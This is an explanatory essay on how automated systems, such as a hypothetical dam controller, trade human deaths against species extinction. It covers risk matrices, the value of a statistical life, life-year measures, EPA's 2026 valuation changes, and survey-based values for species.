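# Weighing human lives against species and other harms in automated decisions

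## The problem: harms measured in different units

An automated harm trade-off arises when software has to choose between options that cause different kinds of harm. One option may put more people at risk of death, while another may raise the chance that a species goes extinct or cause more animals to suffer. Deaths are measured as a count, extinction as a probability and financial loss as a sum of money, so the software cannot simply add up the harms and choose the option with the smallest total. Safety engineers, economists and philosophers have all studied how to weigh these harms against each other, mostly in separate literatures.

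Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how a self-driving car's planning module picks a path at every time step by minimising a single number, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. The car distributes risk according to these weights, but according to Wang, nobody claims that they express a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear how much of it.

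Fu, Lin and Xiong (2025), in *MARLIN*, designed a reservoir controller along similar lines for networks of dams and tested it in simulation on US river data. They state four objectives (safety, supply, ecology and efficiency), but the reward used to train the controller adds together the safety, supply and ecology terms and an adjustment that a language model derives from weather alerts and official notices. The safety term subtracts a penalty whenever the water at a reservoir is above its safe level, and a weight sets how much flooding counts where people live. The ecology term rises with the share of the required ecological flow that the river receives, up to a maximum of one.

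Adding such terms sets an exchange rate, meaning how much of one harm a rule or an agent treats as equal to a given amount of another. If the flood weight at one reservoir is 5, one time step with the water too high is penalized as much as five time steps in which the river gets none of the flow it needs. Neither term counts deaths or extinctions, so the reward puts no explicit value on either. But flooding kills people and low flows kill fish, and the controller applies that rate whenever reducing one would worsen the other.

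A system that must act applies some ranking of harms, whether or not anyone chose it, so leaving out the weights does not help much. The gates of a dam always stand at some height, and leaving them where they are is also a release policy, with its own deaths and damage to the river. A rule that always minimises deaths and uses harm to fish only to break ties gives the fish no weight against even the smallest saving of life. A coin toss treats the options as tied. The resulting ranking can change from one case to the next, and it need not match anyone's considered view of which outcome is worse.

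### The ranking inside a risk matrix

Industry made such rankings long before it had software to act on them. Safety teams decide which hazards to treat first using a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that each axis typically has three to eight bands and that each cell carries a label such as a priority class. If a matrix covers several kinds of loss, each severity band lists the losses of each kind that count as equally bad.

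*AI and Process Safety Ethics*, an essay on safety in the process industries, discusses a representative table with columns for worker safety, the public, the environment and economic loss. The row marked "Very Severe" lists a fatality or multiple serious injuries under worker safety, and a loss of $10 million or more under economic loss. The essay concludes that a company using this table has valued a human life at $10 million. Few of the engineers who fill in such tables discuss that figure. Companies take it from older matrices, copy it from their peers, fit it to insurance limits and past settlements, or are guided by the "value of a statistical life" that regulators use (what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut).

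The table doesn't set the value of a death at exactly $10 million, because the row has no upper limit on money and includes a loss of $1 billion as well. It does commit its users to giving a death the same severity as a $10 million loss, and to placing a death at least one row above a $9 million loss. Similarly, the Ministry of Defence calls the matrix a coarse tool because, when adjacent bands differ by a factor of ten on both axes, the risk inside a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. A matrix therefore sets only a loose exchange rate between harms, but the plant still spends its safety budget according to that rate.

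The ministry's guidance also allows one matrix to rank harm to people, the environment and finances together, provided that the user can equate them in common units such as money. Some matrices lack this conversion. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, cites a matrix for AI risks whose "catastrophic" category includes both death and irreversible significant environmental impact. The review also says that enormous numbers of fatalities are very hard to compare with lasting environmental damage. Yet anyone who uses the matrix is already making a similar comparison, because it puts death and irreversible environmental damage in the same category.

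When people apply the table, a facilitator can overrule a result that seems absurd. *AI and Process Safety Ethics* argues that automation removes this safeguard because an optimiser needs explicit objectives, weights and limits, and that companies will therefore have to state their hidden values openly. The second claim is weaker than the first. Software does need something definite to optimise, but engineers can supply it by tuning for good performance without asking what the numbers mean, as they did with the car planners that Wang describes.

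### The reservoir example

An invented case makes the trade-off small enough to calculate. A controller runs a dam above an inhabited valley. The river below holds an endemic fish, a species that lives nowhere else. The controller can follow one of three release policies, and they differ only in these two respects:

| Policy | Expected human deaths | Chance that the fish goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
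| P | 1 | 3% |
| M | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| F | 3 | 2% |

Expected deaths are an average over what might happen, so a 1% chance of a flood that kills 100 people counts as one expected death. P is the best policy for people, F is the best for the fish, and M lies between them.

One option dominates another when it is better on one measure and at least as good on all the rest. F would rule out a policy with 3.5 deaths and a 2.2% chance of extinction, because F is better on both measures. None of the three policies in the table is dominated, which makes all three Pareto-optimal. This is a weak test, because F would still pass if it caused 3,000 deaths. Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where both options are Pareto-optimal even though the choice is obvious.

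To compare the policies further, the controller needs an exchange rate between extinctions and deaths. Let one extinction count as much as *k* deaths. The total harm, in deaths, is then 1 + 0.03*k* for P and 3 + 0.02*k* for F. Moving from F to P saves two lives and adds one percentage point of extinction risk, so the policies tie when 0.01*k* = 2. This gives *k* = 200, where each policy's total is 7. Below 200, P does less harm than F, and above 200 it does more. A reader who took the "catastrophic" category literally, as making one death equal to one irreversible loss of this kind, would set *k* at 1 and find that P does much less harm, 1.03 against 3.02.

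The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that harm is linear in probability. A 1% chance of extinction counts as one hundredth of an extinction, and a rise from 2% to 3% matters as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. A certain death likewise counts the same as a 1% chance of 100 deaths. Someone who thinks one disaster killing 100 people is worse than 100 separate accidents that kill one person each would reject this and get a different break-even point.

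An operator who sets a limit instead of a weight still implies an exchange rate. If the rule is to keep the extinction risk at or below 2.5% and then minimise deaths, only F qualifies. The controller therefore accepts two more deaths than under P, as it would if the operator had told it that an extinction is worse than 200 deaths.

Moyle and Sturrock (2022) report that dams and reservoirs have played a predominant part in putting 24 of California's 129 native fish species on a path to extinction. In *Trading joules for fish*, Donovan, Bair and colleagues (2024) studied water releases at Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River that help the threatened humpback chub by stranding young trout, which would otherwise grow up to compete with the chub and eat them. These releases cost money because they depart from the most profitable schedule for hydropower.

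The requirement in their model is a limit: the chub population must stay above 4,000 adults over a rolling span of years, with a given level of confidence. To find the cheapest way of meeting it, they replaced the requirement with a penalty for losing the population, then searched for the lowest penalty at which a cost-minimising manager would satisfy it. That penalty is a computing device and no estimate of what the chub are worth, since it depends on the price of electricity and on the confidence level someone picked. Still, it shows how a required chance of survival turns into a price that produces the same behaviour. (In their results the special releases were rarely worth their cost, because crews could remove trout downstream by electrofishing.)

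### Four questions that look like one

People who argue about a number like 200 are often arguing about different things. One person may dispute the size of a harm, doubting that the extinction risk under P is really 3%. Another may accept the 3% but dispute what the harms are worth, thinking 200 deaths far too many, or too few, for a fish species. A third may hold that no number could be right because the two harms can't be valued on the same scale. A fourth may object to who sets the weights, holding that a software contractor should not choose the number.

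The size of a harm is a matter of fact, even when it is uncertain. Hydrologists estimate the floods and biologists estimate the fish's chances of survival, and the accuracy of those estimates doesn't depend on how much anyone values fish.

Even perfect forecasts would not settle what each loss is worth. The worth of the fish species depends heavily on existence value, the value people place on something existing, apart from any use they make of it. Most people who would be sorry to lose the species will never catch, eat or see it. A method that counted only fishing income would put its worth near zero.

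Someone may accept the value given to each harm but doubt that the values belong on one scale. Someone who accepts a single scale may still ask what right the dam's owner, a regulator or the valley's residents had to set the exchange rate between harms. Who sets the rate can change what the machine does. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scored four manoeuvres by how well each suited the reasons of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. A small-gap overtake ranked first and cautious following last when the three parties had equal weight, but cautious following ranked first when the policymaker had enough weight. At certain thresholds, minor shifts in the weights could switch the preferred manoeuvre, as happens at 200 deaths in the reservoir.

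Measuring harms can be kept separate from deciding how much each one matters. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel, where wider sharing evens out access between regions but lengthens transport. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US data and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each. This showed which policies could be ruled out because another did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. They left the choice among the remaining policies, and so the weight of fairness against deaths, to the policy community.

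### No common unit, or no comparison

Much writing on the question of a shared scale does not distinguish incommensurability from incomparability. Chang separates them in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on the subject. Two values are incommensurable when no common unit can measure both. Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no further positive relation holds between them. (Chang believes that there is such a further relation.) It also makes little sense to ask whether P is better than F without specifying a respect, such as better for public safety or better all things considered.

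Two things can be comparable even if they share no unit of measurement. Chang observes that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007, revised 2021) gives a mathematical example. The Greeks did not recognise irrational numbers, so they had no common unit for the side and the diagonal of a square, but they could see that the diagonal was longer. Incomparable things, however, are always incommensurable, because any two things measured in the same unit can be ranked.

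Writers use "incommensurable" differently, which can confuse even careful readers. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal, as does a later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, McCay first discusses considerations that no single metric can capture, then outcomes that an AI system "can't compare on a shared scale". That wording leaves open whether the system could compare them in some other way.

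This difference matters a lot for the controller. Even if human lives and the survival of a species have no common unit, most people would say that it is wrong to let 3,000 people die to cut the extinction risk by one percentage point, and a controller could act on that judgment without a value for *k*. But if P and F are incomparable, there is no correct *k* for choosing between them, so more research will not find one. Philosophers disagree about whether options are ever incomparable in this sense.

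Anyone building or judging such a controller does best to leave that dispute until there are figures to apply it to. The first step is to value the deaths and the loss of the fish separately. The second is to test those values, since a survey answer that stays the same when the harm doubles is poor evidence of what the harm is worth. Until both steps are done, it isn't clear what there is to compare or whether it can be compared at all. The builder then picks a rule for combining the measures, and finally decides what the dam should do if some defensible values of *k* fall below 200 and others above it.

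## Valuing human life and health

Economists usually value a reduction in deaths by finding out what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the cut in risk, $100 ÷ 0.00001, gives the same answer. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 100,000 would have died.

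The $100 is each person's willingness to pay (WTP), the most that person would give up to obtain a good or avoid a harm. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) stress that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life". It is a rate that holds for small risks. Someone who pays $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 might pay nearly $1,000 to remove one ten times as large. But the same person could not pay $10 million to escape certain death without having $10 million, and might refuse any sum in exchange for dying.

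A standard model makes the rate exact. Let *p* be a person's risk of death, *w* their wealth, *u*(*w*) their utility if they live and *v*(*w*) the utility of leaving that wealth to others. Their expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u*(*w*) + *p* *v*(*w*). The wealth they would give up per unit of risk, for a very small cut in risk, is

VSL = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*) + *p* *v*′(*w*)]

In the formula for the value of a statistical life (VSL), the numerator is how much better it is for a person to live than to die, and the denominator is what one more dollar is worth to them on average. A dollar matters less to a rich person, so the VSL rises with wealth even if rich and poor people enjoy life equally. The model also implies that willingness to pay should be almost proportional to the cut in risk when the cut is small, and researchers can test this with surveys.

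This way of valuing safety goes back to Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Analysts at the time often valued a death by the earnings it cut off, so they counted a retired person's death as almost no loss. Schelling argued that they should ask what a lower risk is worth to the people who bear it. He distinguished this from rescuing a known individual, for whom strangers readily send money. Later experiments support this distinction. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) describes a study by Kogut and Ritov in Israel that asked for donations towards $300,000 of cancer treatment. People gave much more when they saw one child than when they saw a group of eight who needed the same total.

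The lives at stake in the reservoir controller's decisions, described in the first section, are statistical only while it is choosing a release policy. If 20,000 people live in the valley, the two extra expected deaths under policy F add a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each person. At a VSL of $10 million, each would pay about $1,000 to avoid that risk. The VSL doesn't help decide whether to shut the gates when a camera shows a kayaker just below the dam.

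### What wages reveal

Most of the US estimates come from the labour market, where an employer generally has to pay more to fill a dangerous job than a safe one that is otherwise the same. Economists collect data on thousands of workers, match each job to a death rate for its industry or occupation, and fit an equation such as

ln(*wage*) = *a* + *b* × *risk* + *c* × *other traits* + error

The other traits include education, experience and region. The coefficient *b* is the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more unit of risk when the measured traits stay the same.

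To turn *b* into a VSL, suppose the equation measures risk in deaths per 100,000 workers a year and *b* is 0.002. A worker on $60,000 then earns 0.2%, or $120, more a year for each extra death per 100,000. Together, 100,000 such workers earn an extra $12 million a year for one more expected death, so the VSL is $12 million.

The equation can overestimate or underestimate the VSL. Roofing is hot, exhausting and dangerous, and if the data omit heat and exhaustion, *b* includes the extra pay for them and the VSL comes out too high. But workers with skills that aren't recorded in the data can often get jobs that are both safe and well paid, which makes *b* too low. Workers may also misjudge the risk. If those in the example think the extra risk is only half its true size, they are accepting $120 for what they believe is 0.5 deaths per 100,000, which implies a VSL of $24 million. Older studies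 also assigned the same risk to everyone in an industry, so a mining company's clerks were treated as if they faced the same danger as its miners. Since 1992, a federal census of fatal injuries at work has allowed finer estimates of risk.

Publication bias is harder to detect. A noisy study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the noisy studies they publish will tend to report a high value of a statistical life (VSL). Meta-analysts check for this bias by plotting estimates against their standard errors, and correct for it by extending the fitted line to a standard error of zero. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) found that such a correction cut the average VSL from wage studies by 70–80%.

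Kip Viscusi, an economist who has worked on these estimates since the 1970s, replied in 2018 that much of this depends on which estimates the analysis includes. Using only the "best" estimate from each study, he got a corrected VSL of $3.5 million, or $4.4 million for studies that used the federal injury census. Using every reported estimate more than doubled these figures, to $8.1 million and $11.4 million. The second approach avoids relying on the researchers' choice of a preferred estimate, which is a likely source of bias.

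### Asking people about risk

Researchers can survey people about the hazard in question instead of using a value estimated from workplace risks. They first explain the risk, often with a grid in which coloured squares represent deaths, and check that respondents understand it. They then describe a product or programme that would lower the risk by a set amount and ask whether respondents would pay a stated price for it. They vary the price across respondents and estimate average WTP from the share who say yes at each price. Dividing average WTP by the reduction in risk gives the VSL.

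Researchers can also show different groups different cuts in risk, to test whether the amount people would pay is nearly proportional to the size of the cut, as the model predicts. Usually it isn't. Krupnick and colleagues (2002) asked residents of Ontario about reductions of 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000 spread over ten years. The smaller cut implied a VSL of about C$3.8 million and the larger one about C$1.2 million, so people would pay only around 1.6 times as much for five times the reduction in risk. The VSL therefore depends heavily on the size of the cut the researcher chooses. Better visual aids can help. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) got answers much closer to proportional from people who saw the risk as an array of dots.

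Judgments about other people's lives can be even less sensitive to the number at stake. Slovic describes an experiment that asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, but 100,000 when 290,000 were, which implies values of $1,111 and $100 per life. Such results are part of a wider dispute over whether survey values can be trusted at all. The dispute matters even more for species, because labour-market data cannot be used to value them.

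### The official figures

US agencies publish the VSLs that their analysts must use. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen only through adjustments for prices and real incomes. The department's method dates from *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013), which averaged nine wage studies.

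The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a lower value based on older evidence. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates that range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. Only five of the estimates come from surveys, and all five are below the mean. The underlying studies were published between 1974 and 1991, before the federal injury census existed, and EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated preferences. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024), in *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*, reviewed newer US research to find replacements for them.

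Part of the gap between the two agencies' figures comes from their different dates. The transportation figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, 17% above EPA's. The UK Department for Transport used a much lower value in the early 2020s, a little over £2 million for preventing a road death, including lost output and medical costs. The core of that figure comes from a survey of 167 people in the late 1990s. British incomes are lower than American ones, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap, so most of it probably comes from the methods.

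Such gaps can change which policy the controller chooses. Dividing a money value for the species by the VSL gives *k*, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction. Policies P and F tie when *k* is 200. If losing the fish counted as a harm of $2.3 billion in 2022 dollars (an invented figure), EPA's VSL would make *k* about 215 and favour F, the policy that protects the fish. The Department of Transportation's VSL would make *k* 184 and favour P, which saves two more people.

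All these figures also come from risks unlike a dam flood. EPA lists eight features that affect how people see a risk, including whether they chose it, whether they can control it and whether it could be catastrophic. Families downstream of a dam mostly haven't accepted the danger in return for pay, as a roofer has, and a flood could kill many people at once. EPA says there is no consensus on how much, or even in which direction, such features should change the VSL, so it recommends the same figure for nearly everything.

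### Should poorer people's lives count for less?

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. Analysts use it to carry a VSL from one population to another:

VSL in B = VSL in A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^elasticity

Starting from a US VSL of $10.7 million, the VSL for a country with a tenth of US income is about $4.3 million with an income elasticity of 0.4, $1.07 million with an elasticity of 1 and about $340,000 with an elasticity of 1.5. EPA uses a range of 0.08 to 1.0 to adjust for growth in US incomes over time. For international work, OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* sets out base figures for groups of countries and rules for adjusting them. Robinson and Campbell-Lendrum calculate a VSL for each member state of the World Health Organization from its national income per head.

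Careless use of the formula can cause outrage. Several governments protested when a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 report drew on estimates that valued a death in a rich country at up to fifteen times a death in a poor one.

The best case for adjusting the value of a life for income is that the people who get the safety often pay for it. If a poor country values each road death at $10.7 million, it will build crash barriers with money that its citizens would rather spend on food or schools. That argument fails when someone else pays, and it fails badly when someone else causes the harm. A rich country can't justify sending its pollution to a poor one on the grounds that the victims would have paid little to stop it, since they would have paid little only because they were poor. The relevant measure there may be their willingness to accept (WTA), the least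 they would take as compensation for a loss, which low wealth reduces much less.

Within the United States, the EPA adjusts the value of a statistical life (VSL) for expected income growth over time but uses the same value for rich and poor people alive today. This departs from strict willingness to pay (WTP) but treats people more equally. A uniform value would also be the safer default for the controller, because software that valued lives by local income could reduce its calculated losses by steering floodwater towards poorer areas.

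### Counting years instead of deaths

A VSL treats the death of an 80-year-old and the death of a 30-year-old as equal losses. Other units count what each person stands to lose:

- The value of a statistical life-year divides the VSL by remaining life expectancy. With 40 years left and no discounting, $10.7 million becomes $267,500 a year.
- The quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) multiplies each year by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The UK Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices.
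- The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. It measures a loss, so a good policy averts DALYs. Some decision software, such as the Japanese system LIME3, puts a price on it.
- The wellbeing-year (WELLBY) is a one-point change, for one person for one year, in life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The Treasury's central value is £13,000 in 2019 prices.

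An invented case shows how much the choice matters. One warning system would cut a 30-year-old's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, and another would cut an 80-year-old's by 3 in 1,000. The budget covers one of them. The younger person would live another 50 years with a chronic illness that has a health weight of 0.4, but rates life at 7 out of 10. The older person would live another 9 years with a weight of 0.8, and rates life at 8. Without discounting, the expected gains are as follows:

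| Unit | 30-year-old | 80-year-old | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 0.001 | 0.003 | 80-year-old |
| Life-years | 0.05 | 0.027 | 30-year-old |
| QALYs | 0.02 | 0.0216 | 80-year-old |
| DALYs averted (early death only) | 0.05 | 0.027 | 30-year-old |
| WELLBYs | 0.35 | 0.216 | 30-year-old |

The older person scores higher in the QALY row because illness makes each of the younger person's years count for less. Disability advocates object to this, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The count of years lost to early death does not depend on how ill the person already was. The WELLBY is based on people's ratings of their own satisfaction with life, and many who live with a long illness report more satisfaction than healthy people would expect.

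WTP does not clearly rise with life expectancy, and EPA finds the evidence on age mixed. Several wage studies show the VSL peaking in middle age and then falling, others show it rising with age, and one survey found a 20% drop from age 70 that was not statistically significant. Older people have fewer years left, but they may also value each one more. For these reasons the agency does not recommend a fixed value per life-year. *A Tale of the Tails* criticises "arbitrary senior discounts", though it accepts the value per life-year for small changes in life expectancy. For children, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had proposed doubling the adult VSL, but it dropped the idea in February 2026 in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), which cites Viscusi's objection that the approach had "no sound rationale".

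For the reservoir, the choice between counting deaths and counting life-years matters most if floods and safe releases threaten different people. If the two extra people who would die under F are care home residents living by the river, with 9 years left each, the extra loss is 18 life-years. If they are campers with 50 years left each, it is 100.

### EPA stops pricing deaths from air pollution

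In January 2026, EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to preventing one large group of deaths. The change came with a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. These gases help form ozone and fine particles, and breathing fine particles raises the risk of early death. In its economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) said it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing ozone or fine particles. It would keep estimating emissions in tons, and would resume monetizing the benefits once it was confident enough in its models.

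The agency's main stated reason was that its earlier analyses had given the public single figures that were more precise than the science could support. It singled out a shortcut that multiplies the tons of pollution avoided by an average national benefit per ton, even though a ton released upwind of a city does more damage than one released over empty land. It also questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets federal standards, since effects at low concentrations are harder to determine.

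Most of these doubts concern how many people the pollution kills. The monetary value of each death is only one item in a list of uncertainties, so the decision is hardly a rejection of the value of a statistical life (VSL). But it still leaves the deaths without a monetary value.

Hubbell and Krupnick answer that EPA had reported uncertainty for decades, with ranges, sensitivity tests and a formal survey of experts, and that outside reviewers had repeatedly approved its methods. They also note that the federal standard is a policy judgment and that the evidence supports harm at concentrations below it, with no safe threshold. Hubbell once led the EPA group that produced these estimates, so he is defending his own work. Their strongest argument, which doesn't depend on trusting experts, is that costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still puts a dollar value on them. It is hard to see why uncertainty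 would justify leaving out benefits but not costs. In the turbine analysis, EPA estimates the rule's net savings at $33.8 million to $87.0 million at a 3% discount rate. That range assumes that two to four turbines of one type would be built, and the agency says its figures for control costs are probably too high.

The amounts at stake in this rule were small. EPA expected emissions in 2032 to fall by between 15 and 296 tons compared with the old standard. The version proposed in 2024 would have cut them by 2,659 tons, according to a petition from the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups, and EPA had then valued the health benefits at $107 million to $505 million. The groups asked the agency to reconsider on 16 March 2026, and the same day they and others sued in the federal appeals court in Washington (Environmental Defense Fund, *EDF, Allies Sue Trump EPA over Weakened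 Limits on Smog-Forming Pollution*, 2026). They may struggle to force a return to the old method. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how, in remarks republished by his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

Much larger rules followed, including the September 2026 repeal of most of EPA's greenhouse gas limits for power plants, which EPA (2026) estimated would save up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, co-written by Hubbell and published in November, estimated that the health benefits lost to dirtier air were worth more than twice those savings. It projected 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the repeal and the rollback of vehicle standards combined, including one rollback that EPA had only announced. These modelled estimates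 depend on how much electricity data centres and other users will need. Even so, counting the deaths gives a better estimate than ignoring them unless the error is very large.

### What an optimiser does with an unpriced harm

A person who reads the turbine analysis can still give some weight to the tons of pollution and the pages on heart and lung disease, but software that minimises a total cannot. Suppose the software minimises *C* + *vD*, where *C* is cost in dollars, *D* is expected deaths and *v* is the price of a death. It will pay for safety measures as long as the next death avoided costs less than *v*. If *v* is $10.7 million, it accepts a flood barrier that costs $5 million per death avoided. If *v* is zero, it rejects a barrier that costs one dollar per death avoided and accepts any number of extra deaths to save a dollar, even if it records *D* in a log.

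The reservoir controller behaves the same way. If its operator puts a price on the fish's extinction but not on human deaths, the controller chooses F, because F has the lowest extinction risk. It does so at any positive price, however many people F would kill.

Uncertainty about the dollar value of a life is a poor reason to set it to zero. All 26 estimates behind EPA's value of a statistical life (VSL) are above $1 million, so even the lowest is closer to the others than zero is. When the number of deaths is uncertain, an analysis should still include an estimate, though a smaller one. If scientists thought it equally likely that pollution below the federal standard kills 1,000 people or nobody, the expected number would be 500.

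## Valuing species and individual animals

The controller can't convert the extinction of the fish into deaths without a value for the fish, and the $2.3 billion in the previous section was invented. Economists who estimate a species' value usually split it into parts, because each part needs a different method. *A review of the economic benefits of species and habitat conservation* (Kroeger and Manalo, 2006) divides it into direct use, indirect use and passive use.

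Direct use includes hunting, fishing, eating and watching animals. Cowboy State Daily's *Tourism Study Says Each Grizzly Worth About $50,000 A Year To Yellowstone* (2025) reports an estimate by Leslie Richardson of the National Park Service and Aaron Enriquez of the US Geological Survey, based on a 2009 survey of park visitors. The $50,000 covers only what visitors gain from seeing bears. Indirect use covers ecological services such as pollination, pest control and carcass removal, which people may benefit from without noticing.

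Passive use value is another name for the existence value described in the first section. It often includes the wish to leave a species to future generations. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, explain that surveys are usually the only way to measure it. Someone can be glad that blue whales exist without buying anything or traveling anywhere, so market data don't capture this value.

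### Existence value and intrinsic value

The idea came from John Krutilla, an economist who studied dams. In 1958 he co-wrote a cost-benefit analysis of rival dam projects on the Snake River that treated the beauty of the wilderness as outside economics. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) describes how he changed his mind. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), he argued that some people value the "mere existence" of biological variety and are worse off when it disappears, which makes their loss part of the cost of building a dam, along with materials such as concrete.

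Krutilla gave two more reasons to put weight on preservation. Extinction is irreversible, while a valley left alone can still be dammed later, so keeping a species has an option value even for people who don't care about it yet. He also expected technology to keep finding substitutes for timber and ore but not for wild places, which would make wild places more valuable over time.

Krutilla admired the ecologist Aldo Leopold but disagreed with him about the economic importance of species. Leopold doubted that more than 5% of Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals had any economic use, and complained that when people love a threatened species, they "invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". Krutilla thought that people's love for a species was itself a source of economic importance.

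Some philosophers and naturalists think a species also has intrinsic value, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wrote that rattlesnakes are "good for themselves". If everyone stopped caring about the fish, its existence value would fall to zero but its intrinsic value would stay the same. Richard Routley defended such a view in 1973 by imagining the last person on Earth, who destroys every other living thing just before dying. Most people think this would be wrong, even though nobody would be left to miss what was destroyed.

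An opponent can reply that the people judging the case are alive and apply their own values to it. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, argues that environmentally harmful policies are not justified even if no value is independent of humans. People can value a species for its own sake, whatever the ultimate source of that value.

The dispute still matters for the controller, because a survey cannot detect intrinsic value. A respondent who believes in it might offer $50 to save the fish, but the amount also depends on the respondent's income. Anyone who wants to include intrinsic value has to set its weight by judgement or protect the species with a limit.

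### Multiplying by households

A survey normally produces an average willingness to pay (WTP) per household. To get a value for the species, analysts multiply it by the number of households whose losses count. Suppose households would pay an average of $20 each, once, to prevent the certain extinction of the fish. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10.7 million, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction, *k*, depends on who is included:

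| Who counts | Households | Value of the fish | *k* | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valley | 8,000 | $160,000 | 0.015 | P |
| The region | 4 million | $80 million | 7.5 | P |
| The United States | 130 million | $2.6 billion | 243 | F |
| The world | 2 billion | $40 billion | 3,700 | F |

Nothing about the fish or the flood risk changes from row to row. The policies tie at 107 million households.

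The world row is too simple, because people far away may care less and many have much less money. But small payments from a huge population still add up. If each US household would pay $20 and every other household in the world $1, the total would be about $4.5 billion, which makes *k* about 420.

People who don't answer the survey cause a similar problem. In a survey of US households about the northern spotted owl, 46% responded. If the same share answered the fish survey and the analyst assumed that the rest would pay nothing, the US total would fall to $1.2 billion and *k* to 112, which favours P. Non-respondents probably care less than respondents on average, but some of them would probably pay something.

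Willingness to pay (WTP) can't determine whose losses should count. A national agency usually counts only its own citizens, and a local dam owner might count only people in the valley. If the aim is to include everyone who is worse off, there is no good reason to exclude people because they live across a border.

The usual calculation also treats people and fish differently. The VSL includes what the valley's residents would pay for their own safety but not what strangers would pay to keep them safe, while almost all the fish's value comes from what strangers would pay to protect it. Economists leave out strangers' concern for the residents because someone who cares about the residents' overall welfare also cares about the costs they bear, so counting only the concern for their safety would overstate the benefit. This reasoning doesn't apply to strangers who care specifically about preventing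 deaths. If there are many of them, the calculation makes *k* too high.

### What surveys have found

Richardson and Loomis (2009), in *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, collected 67 estimates from 31 US studies and converted them to 2006 dollars. Households were willing to pay an average of $81 a year for salmon and steelhead, $65 for owls and $40 for sea otters. In studies that asked for a single payment, the averages were $61 for wolves, $240 for humpback whales and $297 for bald eagles. The closest matches to the reservoir's fish are obscure river species, valued at $8 a year for the striped shiner, $12 for the squawfish and $38 for the silvery minnow.

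They also fitted equations that predict willingness to pay for species nobody has surveyed. In one example, a 50% increase in sea otters is worth about $88 per household, or $88 million for a million households. For a 100% change in the population of a non-charismatic fish, the prediction is about $74 per household. That is much more than the surveys found for the three obscure fish, probably because many of the fish studies concerned salmon, which people catch and eat. On average, the equation's predictions differed from the estimates used to fit it by 34% for annual payments and 45% for single payments.

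A later meta-analysis, *The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019), covers more of the world. It combined 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries and found an average of $414 per household, in total rather than per year. Individual estimates ranged from $1 to $4,400. The model's predictions for studies left out of it had an average error of 48%.

Their co-author David Pannell harshly criticized the source studies in *317. The worth of wildlife* (2019), a post on the blog Pannell Discussions. He wrote that many researchers had asked survey respondents about "protecting" a species without explaining how likely it was to go extinct otherwise. The team had to discard a lot of studies for such reasons. Answers to such vague questions can't be used to calculate the value of one percentage point of extinction risk, which the controller needs.

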